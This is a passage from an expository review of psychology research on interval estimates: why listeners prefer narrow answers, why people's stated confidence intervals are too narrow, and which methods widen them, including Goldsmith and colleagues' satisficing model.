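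Poor numeracy doesn't seem to explain the effect. Of the 170 Norwegian students, 130 also took a numeracy test, and those with higher scores distinguished more sharply between the wide and narrow forecasts. Researchers who count hit rates score an interval only by whether it contains the outcome.

However, the wording of a limit matters. In another experiment, 195 students read that experts expected a lake to rise by 20 to 60 cm, and completed one hydrologist's statement that the level "can increase by … cm". Most wrote 60. When the lake then rose by 70 cm, those students gave the statement an average accuracy rating of 5.7, although they had used it to give the top of the range. The 10 cm miss mattered little because "can" doesn't rule out a larger rise.

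### Correct answers and preferred answers

Two findings seem to conflict: 90% of people preferred an estimate that missed the truth, yet people rate such estimates as wrong. The difference in what the experiments asked partly explains this. Teigen and colleagues point out that their participants rated correctness, while Yaniv and Foster's stated a preference. Someone can agree that "50 to 300" is correct and still think it a poor answer.

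They also observe that the rejected wide intervals were quite misleading because they barely included the truth. This fairly describes the education item and the distance item, where 713 is near the bottom of "700 to 1500", but not the UN item, where 159 is close to the middle of "50 to 300". Participants rejected that range even though it was centred on the truth about as well as the narrow one was.

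Ratings of trust are more useful here than ratings of correctness, because they concern whether a listener would go back to the same speaker. Teigen and colleagues collected both from 180 Norwegian students. One hydrologist said that a lake would most likely rise by 40 cm, and another said 20 to 60 cm. Students then learned the actual rise and rated each forecaster's accuracy, apparent expertise and trustworthiness in future forecasts. The table combines the ratings of expertise and future trust, as Teigen and colleagues did.

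| Actual rise | Correctness: "40 cm" | Correctness: "20–60 cm" | Expertise and trust: "40 cm" | Expertise and trust: "20–60 cm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 6.5 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| 50 cm | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 60 cm | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 70 cm | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Both forecasts have the same centre, so closeness to the outcome can't explain the differences in ratings. At 50 cm, students rated the range as clearly more correct but trusted the two forecasters about equally, giving the one who said "40 cm" some credit for precision even though she was wrong. At 60 cm, they no longer gave her that credit. Linear interpolation between the ratings suggests that students would trust the two equally at an error of about 12 cm.

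Averaged over the four outcomes, trust was the same for both forecasters, but it varied much more for the one who gave a single number. Her rating rose a full point on the seven-point scale when she was exactly right and fell sharply when she was far off. The other forecaster's rating hardly changed as long as the outcome was within his range. With listeners like these, a single number would suit a forecaster who is usually within 10 cm, and the range would suit one who often misses by 20 cm.

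The correctness ratings for "40 cm" also follow Dietvorst's pattern. They fell by 2.2 points over the first 10 cm of error, 0.7 over the next 10 cm and 0.6 over the last 10 cm. The additive model subtracts the same amount for each unit of error, which seems wrong for listeners who feel that a forecast is right, almost right or wrong.

A listener's attitude to error changes the best guess as well as the best width. In Dietvorst's illustration, a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with higher numbers more likely. The mean is 3.2, the median is 4 and the most likely number is 5. Someone who minds each unit of error equally should predict 4, as a speaker would for an additive listener. Someone who mainly wants to be exactly right should predict 5 and accept a larger error on average. Dietvorst's participants tended to predict the most likely outcome, and they also preferred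 statistical models built with this second attitude to error.

### Picking the winner

When an outcome divides into categories, people care whether a forecast gets the category right, even if the forecast doesn't state a range. A 2024 poster by Naborn and Jonathan Bogard, *The Pick-the-Winner-Picker Heuristic*, reports an experiment in which 164 people judged two election forecasts. One pundit predicted that Smith would win by 9%, and another predicted that Jones would win by 1%. Smith won by 3%. The Jones forecast was closer, off by four points rather than six, but participants preferred the pundit who had picked the winner. The effect was medium-sized (0.58 standard deviations).

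Here the more popular answer is further from the truth, which counts against the idea that listeners want only accuracy. In an election, though, the winner matters far more than the margin, so a forecast that names the wrong winner is wrong about the main thing.

A second experiment, with 443 people, changed how much the category mattered. One fan predicted that the Wildcats would lead a game by 10 points, and another predicted that the Bulldogs would lead by 3. The Wildcats led by 2. Some participants were told this was the final score, and others that it was the half-time score, when the lead does not yet determine the winner. Participants' preference for the fan who had picked the right team was weaker in the half-time version.

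So listeners seem to judge an answer on the aspect of the outcome they think is important. With "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", nothing important changes at 150, so a listener may not mind that the true number is nine members higher. If the question had been whether the UN had more than 150 members, "140 to 150" might have looked much worse. Width and distance alone can't predict this, because they don't reflect what the listener wants to use the answer for.

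People who choose an adviser for having picked past winners can also end up with slightly worse forecasts. Naborn simulated a tournament with professional forecasts of American football games. Forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the winner of the next game than forecasters who had come closer on the margin.

### Narrow answers as a sign of knowledge

The senator was choosing an aide for the future rather than the better of two past answers. A narrow interval could be more useful to the senator as evidence of what the aide knows than as an estimate of spending.

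In Quillien and colleagues' bell-curve account, the better answer is the one whose imagined curve is higher at the true value. Whether this inference is reasonable then depends on how often the listener expects intervals of this kind to contain the truth. A miss counts heavily against the speaker if the listener expects nearly all of them to contain it, but if he expects half of them to miss, a miss is unremarkable and the narrow interval may still show more knowledge.

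The narrow estimate is the better choice for the UN item if the listener expects fewer than about 64% of such intervals to contain the truth. The threshold is 91% for the distance between Chicago and New York and 47% for education spending. Yaniv and Foster's students had a hit rate of 43%, which is below all three thresholds. A listener with a realistic idea of how people make intervals would therefore be right to choose the narrow answer for all three items, as long as a bell curve fairly represents the speaker's beliefs.

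The 90% who preferred "140 to 150" to "50 to 300" need not have been willing to give up truth. They may have correctly inferred that the person who gave the narrower range knew more about the United Nations. This reasoning would fail for a speaker whose intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. On the UN and education items, the listener would then choose the worse informed of the two aides.

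Listeners also draw this inference before they know the outcome. Teigen and colleagues gave 250 Americans two geologists' predictions about a lava flow, "25 to 35 km" and "5 to 55 km". For some participants, both geologists added that the most likely distance was 30 km. Asked which geologist seemed more certain, 88% chose the one who gave the narrow range, and 87% thought that geologist was using the more advanced prediction models.

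The participants knew nothing about either geologist apart from the forecasts, so the narrower range alone made one geologist look more competent. Stating the most likely distance did not change this impression. The narrow forecast was also riskier, and when the lava flowed 45 km or more, participants rated it as much less correct than the wide one.

The impression largely disappeared when the forecasts came with probabilities. In the flood experiment with the 50% and 90% ranges, 87% of participants thought the geologist who gave the wide range was more certain, and 58% thought he had the more advanced models. Apparently, people judge a speaker's confidence by the width of the range when they have no better information, but not when the speaker states that confidence directly.

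Listeners' existing beliefs about a speaker probably matter too. Nakamura (2010), in *Wrong prediction by experts provide more support than that by novices*, followed up the work on bold predictions and found that people gave more credit to wrong predictions when experts had made them. A bold claim is easier to read as a near miss, rather than a wild guess, when it comes from an expert instead of a novice.

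### Advice with a range attached

Experiments on advice mostly don't find that people avoid advisers who admit uncertainty, though we would expect this if narrow answers look competent. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes a series of studies that Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons published in 2018. In some of them, participants predicted the results of that day's sports games with help from advisers. The advice was always good because it drew on betting markets, and the experimenters changed only how much confidence the advisers expressed.

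Participants did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a percentage. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice. But they rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure" or that a team would "probably" win.

These results suggest that listeners distinguish the uncertainty of an event from the competence of the person describing it. An adviser who gives a team a 63% chance of winning is being quite exact about an uncertain game. "Probably" covers anything from slightly more than half to near certainty, and "I'm not sure" draws attention to the adviser. A percentage is a finer-grained answer than "probably", so the preference for percentages is consistent with listeners valuing informativeness.

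Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, measured whether people acted on advice, which they can ignore even when they rate the adviser highly. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted sporting events, other people's survey answers and similar quantities, and could earn money for good predictions. They followed numerical advice at least as much when it came with a confidence interval as when it didn't.

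The advisers in these studies gave an interval along with an estimate, whereas the senator's aides gave an interval instead of an estimate. A listener who hears "24 points, and I'm 95% sure it will be between 10 and 38" still has a single number to use, and also learns how far to rely on it. The studies therefore show that people accept honest intervals around a best guess, but not that they would be content with "10 to 38" alone.

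Experiments with weather forecasts gave similar results. Teigen and colleagues cite experiments by Joslyn, Nemec and Savelli in which people without special training saw temperature forecasts shown graphically with 80% intervals. The participants drew reasonable conclusions about how much the temperature might vary, and the intervals increased their trust in the forecaster.

### When listeners favour the narrow answer

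Rude (2023) describes conflicting findings. Some studies find that overly precise predictions make experts more credible. Others, including van der Bles et al. (2020), find that experts who give ranges are no less credible, and sometimes more so. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

Yaniv and Foster's participants knew the truth, so they could see that "140 to 150" was a near miss. In most conversations, the listener has only the answer and can't tell a near miss from a wildly wrong answer. The ranking studies therefore don't show how much risk such a listener would want a speaker to take. A person who prefers "140 to 150" after learning that the truth is 159 might have preferred "50 to 300" if the truth had been 240. To find out what listeners want in advance, an experimenter would have to show them many answers from each speaker, including the bad misses,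 and ask which speaker they prefer.

With *a* = 0.74, the additive model gives "140 to 150" a loss of 3.10 when the truth is 159, compared with 4.15 for "50 to 300". If the truth were 240, the narrow estimate's loss would rise to 11.2 and the broad one's only to 4.35. Under this model, the narrow estimate is better only when the truth is within about 25 members of 145. A speaker who isn't fairly sure of that should not give it, even though it was popular with people who knew the answer.

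Feedback about a speaker's record also affects whom listeners believe. In experiments where advisers expressed different levels of confidence, confidence made accurate advisers more credible, but people gave low ratings to confident advisers who turned out to be wrong. When information about past accuracy was missing or costly, people believed confident advisers whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to see an adviser's record when the adviser sounded confident.

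That last result makes the incentive to be overprecise stronger than it looked in the previous section, which assumed that listeners check a fixed fraction *q* of answers. If a narrow answer sounds more confident, as it did to Teigen and colleagues' participants, giving one may lower *q*. Listeners would then be least likely to check the answers that most need checking. Nobody seems to have measured whether interval width itself affects checking, so it is still a guess that width works the same way as stated confidence.

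A best guess also gives the listener a single figure to use. When the aide says only "$20 to 40 billion", the senator has to invent a figure to put in the argument. If the aide says "about $24 billion, though it could be anywhere from 20 to 40", the senator can use the $24 billion. This difference may be the main reason why listeners disliked the broad estimates in the ranking studies and accepted the intervals in Gaertig and Simmons's studies. It can't be the only reason, because in the lava experiment stating a best guess did not improve the image of the forecaster who gave the wide range, when a rival gave the same best guess with a narrower range.

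The two groups of studies also tend to use different kinds of question. Rude asks whether the kind of uncertainty listeners perceive could explain the conflicting findings. People distinguish between uncertainty about things that somebody could know and uncertainty that comes from chance. The number of UN members and the education budget for 1987 were matters of record, so a wide range suggests that the aide hasn't looked them up. Nobody can look up the score of tomorrow's game, so an adviser who claims to know it exactly is pretending, and a wide range can look honest.

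## Experiments on how wide people make their intervals

Speakers seem to share listeners' preference for narrow answers, and they give narrow intervals even after an experimenter has told them how often the intervals should contain the truth. Alpert and Raiffa (1982) described the classic demonstration, which they first reported in 1969, in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. Students gave 98% intervals for quantities they were unsure of. The truth fell outside these intervals 42% of the time, compared with the 2% expected if the students had been calibrated.

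Alpert and Raiffa asked students for each end of a range separately. For a 98% interval, students gave one value that the truth had only a 1% chance of falling below and another that it had only a 1% chance of exceeding. They gave 50% intervals in the same way, and only about a third of those contained the truth. If the students' errors followed a bell curve, the 50% intervals would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide, and the 98% intervals about 2.9 times as wide.

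Later experiments have produced similar results. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, a recent paper, reports that people's 90% intervals contained the truth only 30% to 35% of the time.

### Three ways of asking

In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster tested whether the width of people's intervals depends on how they are asked for. They gave three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight.

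One group chose a grain size. Each question had several scales under it, marked every century, decade and so on, and participants circled one interval on whichever scale they liked. They could also write an exact year, or circle the whole range if they knew nothing. They were told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. A second group gave 95% intervals, and a third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error, such as "1930, plus or minus 15 years".

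| Way of asking | Hit rate | Typical normalised error | Widening needed for 95% hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a grain scale | 55% | 0.70 | 9 times |
| 95% interval | 43% | 1.08 | 17 times |
| Best guess, plus or minus | 45% | 0.71 | 15 times |

The grain-scale group's 55% includes answers that covered the whole range and couldn't miss. Without those, its hit rate was 46%, about the same as in the other groups. (Yaniv and Foster's 1990 paper seems to draw on the same data.)

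The 43 people who had to be right 95% of the time did not give significantly wider intervals than people chatting with a friend, and none of them was calibrated. To reach 95%, the most cautious of them would have had to make every interval five times as wide, and the median person 17 times as wide.

Yaniv and Foster illustrate this with someone who estimates the US population at "200 to 260 million". Making that interval 5 times as wide gives "80 to 380 million". Making it 17 times as wide gives a range from below zero to 740 million, from which the listener learns almost nothing.

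The factor of 17 is so large because a few answers were very far off. If errors followed a bell curve, widening intervals about 3.5 times would raise a hit rate of 43% to 95%. But 5.5% of the answers in the 95% group were off by more than ten times the width of their interval, and reducing misses to 5% means widening every interval enough to include some of those. In the grain-scale group, intervals only three times as wide would have contained the truth 80% of the time, and intervals five times as wide 88% of the time. Most of the loss of informativeness comes from capturing the last few hits, so a 95% standard requires people answering general-knowledge questions to give up a lot of informativeness for a small gain in accuracy.

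### Width as a sign of expected error

Yaniv and Foster argue that an interval's width shows roughly how large an error to expect, even when a "95% interval" contains the truth less than half the time. Most people's typical error was between half and one and a half times the width they stated. Someone who answers in decades will usually be off by less than two decades and will rarely be off by a century. In the grain-scale group, only 1.8% of errors were more than ten times the stated width.

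People also made larger errors on the questions for which they gave wider intervals. For the average person, the correlation between interval width and error (on logarithmic scales) was 0.82 in the grain-scale group, 0.76 in the 95% group and 0.71 in the plus-or-minus group. These figures probably overstate how well people can judge their own accuracy, because the questions used different units. Almost anyone will give a wider range, and make a bigger error, for the height of Mount Everest in feet than for the number of countries in the United Nations.

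The hit rates on each scale are better evidence, because the scales were fitted to each question. Yaniv and Foster compared these hit rates with the ones people would have had by putting their best guess for every question on the same scale.

| Scale | Actual hit rate | Hit rate if used for every question |
|---|---|---|
| Second coarsest | 51% | 67% |
| Third | 37% | 43% |
| Fourth | 46% | 24% |
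| Fifth | 55% | 13% |
| Finest | 56% | 5% |

If people had answered every question on the finest scale, they would have been right 5% of the time. When they chose that scale themselves, they were right 56% of the time, so they had a good sense of when they knew the answer. The hit rate on the scales people chose stayed near one half, apart from a dip on the third scale, as we'd expect if people widen their answers roughly in proportion to their uncertainty.

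A listener who hears "1920 to 1930" should therefore understand something like "about 1925, give or take a decade", which is close to the bell-curve reading that Quillien and colleagues proposed. Treating the ends of the interval as limits is dangerous. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, retell the case of an American manufacturer that planned the capacity of a new factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. Demand exceeded the range, and the factory couldn't meet it.

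### Experts

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether experts have higher hit rates than novices, using 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Both groups gave 90% intervals for the same 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences in age or education can't easily explain an effect of expertise. The researchers told participants to expect about four misses in 40.

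| Questions | Experts' hit rate | Novices' hit rate | Experts' midpoints | Experts' intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | closer | narrower |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% | closer | no narrower |

On the percentage questions, experts used their extra knowledge to give more precise answers instead of more reliable ones. Their midpoints were closer to the truth than students' midpoints, which should have raised their hit rate, but they narrowed their intervals enough to cancel nearly all of the gain. On the quantity questions, experts' intervals were no narrower than students', and their hit rate was modestly higher. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of question gave different results because of the size of the numbers. The true answers to the technology questions averaged 27 billion, and students may have struggled to make their intervals wide enough.

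Another 136 students predicted the results for the percentage questions. They correctly expected experts to give closer best guesses and narrower intervals, but they also expected experts' intervals to contain the truth 75% of the time, when the actual figure was 44%. Their prediction for novices, 48%, was much more accurate. So people who ask an expert for a range that is almost sure to contain the truth will be disappointed, although they will get a better best guess.

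Experts don't always give narrower intervals than amateurs. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Önkal and others in which professionals and well-informed amateurs forecast exchange rates and gave 90% intervals of similar width. Both groups' intervals contained the actual rate only 40% to 56% of the time.

### Narrow speakers and narrow questions

Narrower intervals can indicate higher or lower accuracy, depending on whether one compares questions or people. In five experiments, Schul and Yaniv (1997, *Inferring accuracy for judges and items*) found that people who gave narrower intervals had lower hit rates than other people, but questions whose average interval was narrower had higher hit rates than other questions.

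An example shows how both can be true. Suppose Ann and Ben know the same amount, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 on an easy question and 40 on a hard one. Ann's intervals are 20 wide on the easy question and 50 wide on the hard one, while Ben's are 10 and 25. If their errors follow a bell curve, their hit rates are as follows.

| | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
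| Ann (wider) | 68% | 47% | 58% |
| Ben (narrower) | 38% | 25% | 31% |
| Average | 53% | 36% | |

Ben's intervals contain the true answer less often than Ann's because he makes them narrower, not because he knows less. Both are right more often on the easy question because they don't widen their intervals enough on the hard one, where their errors are four times as large but their intervals are only 2.5 times as wide.

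This makes it less safe to infer, as listeners in the last section seemed to, that the aide who gives the narrower range knows more. When two aides answer the same question, the one with the narrower range may just be bolder. The inference is safer when a listener compares one aide's answers to different questions, because her boldness stays roughly constant.

People differ a great deal in how wide they make their intervals. *Self-selected interval judgments compared to point judgments* describes an experiment in which 31 people each judged the weight of boxes 45 times, using intervals of any width they liked. Individual hit rates ranged from 0% to 76% and correlated at 0.82 with a person's average interval width. The overall hit rate was only 21%, perhaps because the boxes were chosen to produce an illusion in which large objects feel lighter than small ones of the same weight.

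The participants then halved each interval three times. The hit rate fell to 10%, then 4%, then 2%, roughly as if they had picked a half at random each time. Although their original intervals were already far too narrow, they evidently had no further knowledge to help them narrow the intervals more.

### Narrow categories

People also favour narrow answers when the answers are categories. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), in *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*, gave people short descriptions of a case and asked them to rank seven categories it might belong to. Some categories contained others. Anyone from Brazil is also from South America, for example, so South America can't be less probable than Brazil. Yet people often ranked the narrower category higher.

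Some participants ranked the categories by how inclined they were to predict each one, and others by probability or by willingness to bet. People put the narrower category first just as often in the probability and betting groups, which casts doubt on Yaniv and Foster's interpretation that the rankings show how strongly people want to be informative. A person might reasonably predict "Brazil" because it is more informative than "South America", but that is no reason to bet on Brazil or rank it as more probable, since South America wins whenever Brazil does.

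Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded that people were judging by representativeness, meaning how closely the description resembled a typical member of the category. A description may bring to mind a typical Brazilian much more readily than a typical South American. It's still possible, as Yaniv and Foster think, that people are so used to giving informative answers that they do it even when betting. But the habit would then cost them money, and one could no longer defend their choices as a sensible way to help a listener.

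### Why the intervals are too narrow

Psychologists have a similar dispute about why people make numerical intervals too narrow. The traditional explanation is that people are overconfident and think their errors are smaller than they are. If so, they should seem overconfident no matter how researchers measure their beliefs.

A rival explanation is that people call only a few possible values to mind. Suppose a speaker's memory would eventually supply a perfectly calibrated spread of values, but she thinks of only *n* of them and reports the lowest and the highest. The truth is equally likely to fall into any of the *n* + 1 gaps between and beyond these values, and *n* − 1 of those gaps lie inside her interval. Her hit rate is therefore

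$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

which is 50% for three values and 60% for four. She would need 19 values to reach 90%, and 39 to reach 95%.

If someone instead gives her an interval and asks how likely it is to contain the truth, she can count how many of her few values fall inside. This estimate is crude, but it is no more likely to be too high than too low. The sampling account thus predicts overprecision when people produce intervals, but not when they evaluate them. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model of judgment built on this idea, lists among the findings it explains that people's own intervals are far too narrow but their evaluations of intervals are well calibrated. According to *The samplr package*, models of this kind also assume that people stop after a fixed number of samples, which would explain why asking for 95% intervals makes so little difference.

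Yaniv and Foster propose that people narrow their intervals to be informative. On this view, people may know quite well that their intervals will often miss, and there is good evidence that they do. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people's actual confidence in their 90% intervals is far below 90%. In one study, people who gave ten such intervals and then estimated how many contained the truth said six on average, rather than nine. This fits either the wish to be informative or the sampling account, but not the idea that people sincerely believe their intervals are 90% certain.

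Results for other confidence levels are also evidence against simple overconfidence. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Budescu and Du in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. People who simply underestimated their errors would give intervals that were too narrow at every level. The evidence is mixed, though, because the 50% intervals in Alpert and Raiffa's study were too narrow.

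#### The argument from the form of the question

Soll and Klayman (2004) found that the form of the question affects how often people's intervals contain the truth. Some participants gave an 80% interval as a single range. Others gave one number that they thought had a 90% chance of being too low and another that they thought had a 90% chance of being too high. The two requests are logically equivalent, but 39% of the single ranges contained the truth, compared with 57% of the ranges made from separate ends.

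Dorst and Mandelkern, whose model of guessing appears in an earlier section, argue that a wish to be informative explains the difference. When people are asked for a range for the UK's population, "60 to 80 million" rules out more than "50 to 100 million", so they have a reason to give the narrower range. When they are asked for a number that is 95% likely to be too low, "60 million" is no more specific than "50 million", so informativeness gives them no reason to prefer either. The same is true of "How many of your ten intervals are correct?", since "nine" is no more specific than "six". In their simulation, people with perfectly calibrated beliefs gave overprecise intervals once *J*, the value they placed on informativeness, reached 3 or 4.

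Soll and Klayman's explanation was different and closer to the sampling account. They thought that considering each end separately makes people search their memory twice and find more varied evidence. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but Alpert and Raiffa's can help because they also asked for each end separately. By Dorst and Mandelkern's argument, this should have removed the pressure to give narrow intervals, yet 42% of the students' 98% intervals missed the true value.

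Another objection is that a person who understands the words "90% confidence interval" should give one, whatever she does in ordinary conversation. Dorst and Mandelkern agree that people are misunderstanding the question, but they doubt that participants had much reason to do otherwise, because most studies didn't reward honest intervals. They add that a habit can be worth having even if it sometimes leads to mistakes. For example, people asked to name the colour of a word's ink often read the word by mistake, but that doesn't mean reading automatically is a bad habit.

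An experimenter could test the point about rewards by paying people according to the interval score, which rewards honest intervals, and explaining how it works. If their hit rate rose close to 90%, the earlier intervals would look like a conversational habit. If it stayed near 50%, people would have to be unable to drop the habit even when it costs them money, and such a habit would be hard to tell apart from a failure to judge their own uncertainty.

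#### Overprecision without intervals

Some experiments have found overprecision without asking for intervals. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* measured how far people shift a single estimate when errors in one direction are penalized more heavily. Suppose that guessing too high is penalized three times as heavily as guessing too low. The best guess is then the number that the truth has a 25% chance of falling below. For a normal belief with standard deviation *s*, that is 0.67*s* below the median, so people should shift their estimates further when they are less sure.

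People shifted their estimates less than their actual knowledge warranted, as if they were overconfident. A wish to be informative can't easily explain this, because every estimate was a single number and shifting it less didn't make it more precise.

Mandel and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much overprecision remains when people can choose both the width of an interval and their confidence in it. Participants gave a lowest and a highest plausible value for percentages, such as the share of survey respondents who had recently petted a cat, and then stated how confident they were in the interval. Because they chose the width themselves, they had no need to claim more confidence than they felt.

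Participants were about 75% confident on average, and their intervals were about 40 percentage points wide. Mandel and colleagues adjusted all the intervals to 80% confidence and found that between 62% and 67% contained the truth. The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore 13 to 18 points, compared with 40 or 50 points in many studies that ask for 90% or 95% intervals. This comparison is loose, because the questions were different and participants couldn't state a confidence below 50%. But it suggests that much of the usual gap comes from asking people to produce an interval for a fixed confidence level, and that a smaller part is real overconfidence.

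Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, argue that people know they lack information but don't know how to allow for this when they spread probability over the possible answers. For example, a person might realise that her guess about a city's rainfall could be well off, but still give probabilities that reflect only how much rain varies around that guess.

### Getting wider intervals

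Warning people that their intervals are too narrow does little good. When Alpert and Raiffa did so, the intervals remained too narrow. They also pointed out that general advice to widen intervals isn't enough, because the right amount of widening varies so much between people and between questions.

Researchers have had more success by changing the task. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided all possible outcomes into ranges and asked people to give each range a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. They then computed a 90% interval by starting with the most probable range and adding its neighbours until the total reached 90%. In one experiment, 103 residents of Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead in three ways: with this method, by giving an ordinary 90% interval, and by naming each end of the interval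 separately. In another, 116 Americans forecast the temperature in Washington, DC.

| Method | Confidence level | Hit rate, ordinary interval | Hit rate, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ends (Soll and Klayman) | 80% | 39% | 57% |
| Separate ends (Haran and colleagues, Pittsburgh) | 90% | 74% | 74% |
| Boxes (Haran and colleagues, Pittsburgh) | 90% | 74% | 88% |
| Boxes (Haran and colleagues, Washington) | 90% | 29% | 74% |

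The boxes made the Pittsburgh intervals wider, averaging 32°F instead of 24°F, but did not bring their midpoints significantly closer to the truth. When participants named the two ends separately, their intervals averaged 33°F, about as wide as with the boxes, but contained the true temperature no more often than the ordinary intervals did. The hit rate in each experiment depends heavily on whether the weather that month was typical, because the participants were all forecasting much the same thing.

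Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubted that filling in the boxes changes what people believe. People given eight boxes may feel they should put something in each one, even those they consider impossible, and this would widen the computed interval without making them less sure of their guess. So Hu and Simmons asked people for a best guess about a football score or a survey result, had some of them fill in boxes, and then measured everyone's confidence in the guess in the same way.

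In ten studies, Hu and Simmons found that filling in the boxes with probabilities usually increased people's confidence and sometimes had no effect on it. They had expected it to reduce confidence, and they think that allocating probabilities strengthens the belief people started with. They also failed to replicate another finding of Haran and colleagues, that people give wider ordinary intervals after using the boxes.

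In the Washington experiment, when the boxes were 10°F wide, the computed intervals averaged about 33°F whether the boxes covered a range of 100°F or 200°F. This counts against the idea that people feel obliged to fill every box, because twice as many boxes should then have produced wider intervals. Someone who only wants a range that contains the truth may not mind whether the method has changed what the forecaster believes. Hu and Simmons's results matter more to someone who hopes the method will make the forecaster more cautious when she makes decisions.

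They also raise a problem for research that treats interval width as a measure of confidence. In one of their studies, people could take 20 cents for certain or bet on their prediction for a chance at 40 cents. Those who rated themselves more confident were more likely to bet (r = 0.28), but the width of a person's 90% interval was almost unrelated to betting (r = −0.05).

Haran and colleagues describe another method, by Winman, Hansson and Juslin, which uses the fact that people are better at evaluating intervals than at producing them. The experimenter presents an interval, and the participant says how likely it is to contain the truth. If the target is 90%, an answer of 70% leads to a wider interval and an answer of 97% to a narrower one. This continues until the participant's stated probability matches the target. The resulting intervals were less overprecise than those people produced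 directly, but participants returned to overprecise intervals as soon as they had to produce their own.

Asking people for the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess seems to make little difference. Several procedures for consulting experts use this order so that the expert won't cling to the best guess, but in three experiments, Mandel and colleagues found that it made intervals neither wider nor better calibrated.

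Extensive training may also help. McKenzie and colleagues mention a study of professional auditors whose 98% intervals for account balances contained the truth 93% of the time, a much smaller shortfall than most studies find. The auditors had received detailed instruction about probability and could revise their answers after discussing them with the experimenters. The study had no untrained comparison group, so the result may be due to the training, the auditors' experience or the type of question.

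The simplest remedy is to keep the interval and change the stated confidence. Yaniv and Foster's participants gave intervals that contained the true answer about half the time, whether they were answering a friend or aiming for 95%. If such a person says "1920 to 1930, but there's about a 50% chance it was in that decade", she is well calibrated and as informative as before. A listener who needs more certainty then knows to ask for a wider range.

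## Experiments on answering from memory and saying "don't know"

Most participants in the interval studies had to answer every question, and many had to aim for a confidence level the experimenter set. In conversation, people set their own standard and can decline to answer. Psychologists at the University of Haifa have studied how people respond under these freer conditions. They first explained people's choices with a confidence threshold and later added a threshold for coarseness.

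### The satisficing model

Goldsmith and colleagues developed their 2002 model from earlier work by Koriat and Goldsmith on when people withhold answers. When people could skip questions, a larger share of their answers was correct, but they gave fewer correct answers in total. They seemed to volunteer an answer whenever their confidence in it passed a threshold.

Goldsmith and colleagues applied the same idea to grain size. A speaker gives the most precise answer that meets her confidence criterion, which is the lowest probability of being correct she will accept. They called this satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

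With a criterion of 80%, the speaker in the first section who half remembers Kennedy's age would say "43 to 47", which she is 85% sure of. With a criterion of 60%, she would say "44 to 46", which she is 65% sure of.

In the rival model, people maximise expected utility. They weigh each answer's chance of being correct against how much a correct answer of that grain size is worth, and give the one with the highest expected value. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula for guesses is a rule of this kind.

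The two models differ on whether confidence in the coarser answer matters. Suppose a utility maximiser is 50% sure of a fine answer. If she is only 55% sure of the coarse one, she would probably stay with the fine answer, because widening barely improves her chance of being right. If she is 95% sure of the coarse one, she has a much stronger reason to switch. A satisficer would do the same in both cases, because she considers only whether 50% is sure enough.

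Goldsmith and colleagues tested this in three experiments with the same 40 general-knowledge questions. Students answered each question with both a narrow and a wide range, such as a 2-year and a 10-year range for the fall of the Berlin Wall. The wide ranges were on average five times as wide as the narrow ones. Students then went back and chose which of the two answers to give. In the first two experiments, they imagined being an expert witness before a government committee, and in the third they could win money.

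| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Questions on which they chose the fine answer | 41% | 30% | 24% |
| Fine answers correct on those questions | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Fine answers correct on the other questions | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| Coarse answers correct on the other questions | 67% | 59% | 57% |

(Ackerman and Goldsmith's 2008 paper puts the share of fine choices at about 55%, which conflicts with the original tables. In those experiments, 55% was the share of *correct* fine answers that students chose to give. They also gave 25% of the incorrect ones.)

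Students mostly chose the coarse answer when the fine one was likely to be wrong. In the second experiment, they also rated their confidence in every answer, and their confidence in the fine answer was enough to predict 81% of their choices correctly. Always predicting the coarse answer would have been right for 70%.

Confidence in the coarse answer added very little to the prediction, and its effect was opposite to the one the utility model implies. At the same level of confidence in the fine answer, students were slightly more likely to give it when they were surer of the coarse one. Goldsmith and colleagues suggest that a general feeling of knowing the subject may encourage people to be precise.

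### What payoffs changed

The third experiment was the most favorable test of the utility model, because students could work out what each answer was worth. A correct fine answer earned 5 shekels on half of the questions and 2 shekels on the other half. A correct coarse answer always earned 1 shekel, and a wrong answer of either kind cost 1 shekel.

If *p* is the chance that the fine answer is correct and *r* is the chance that the coarse one is, the expected earnings in shekels are:

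| | Fine answer | Coarse answer | Fine answer pays better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shekel questions | 6*p* − 1 | 2*r* − 1 | *p* is more than a third of *r* |
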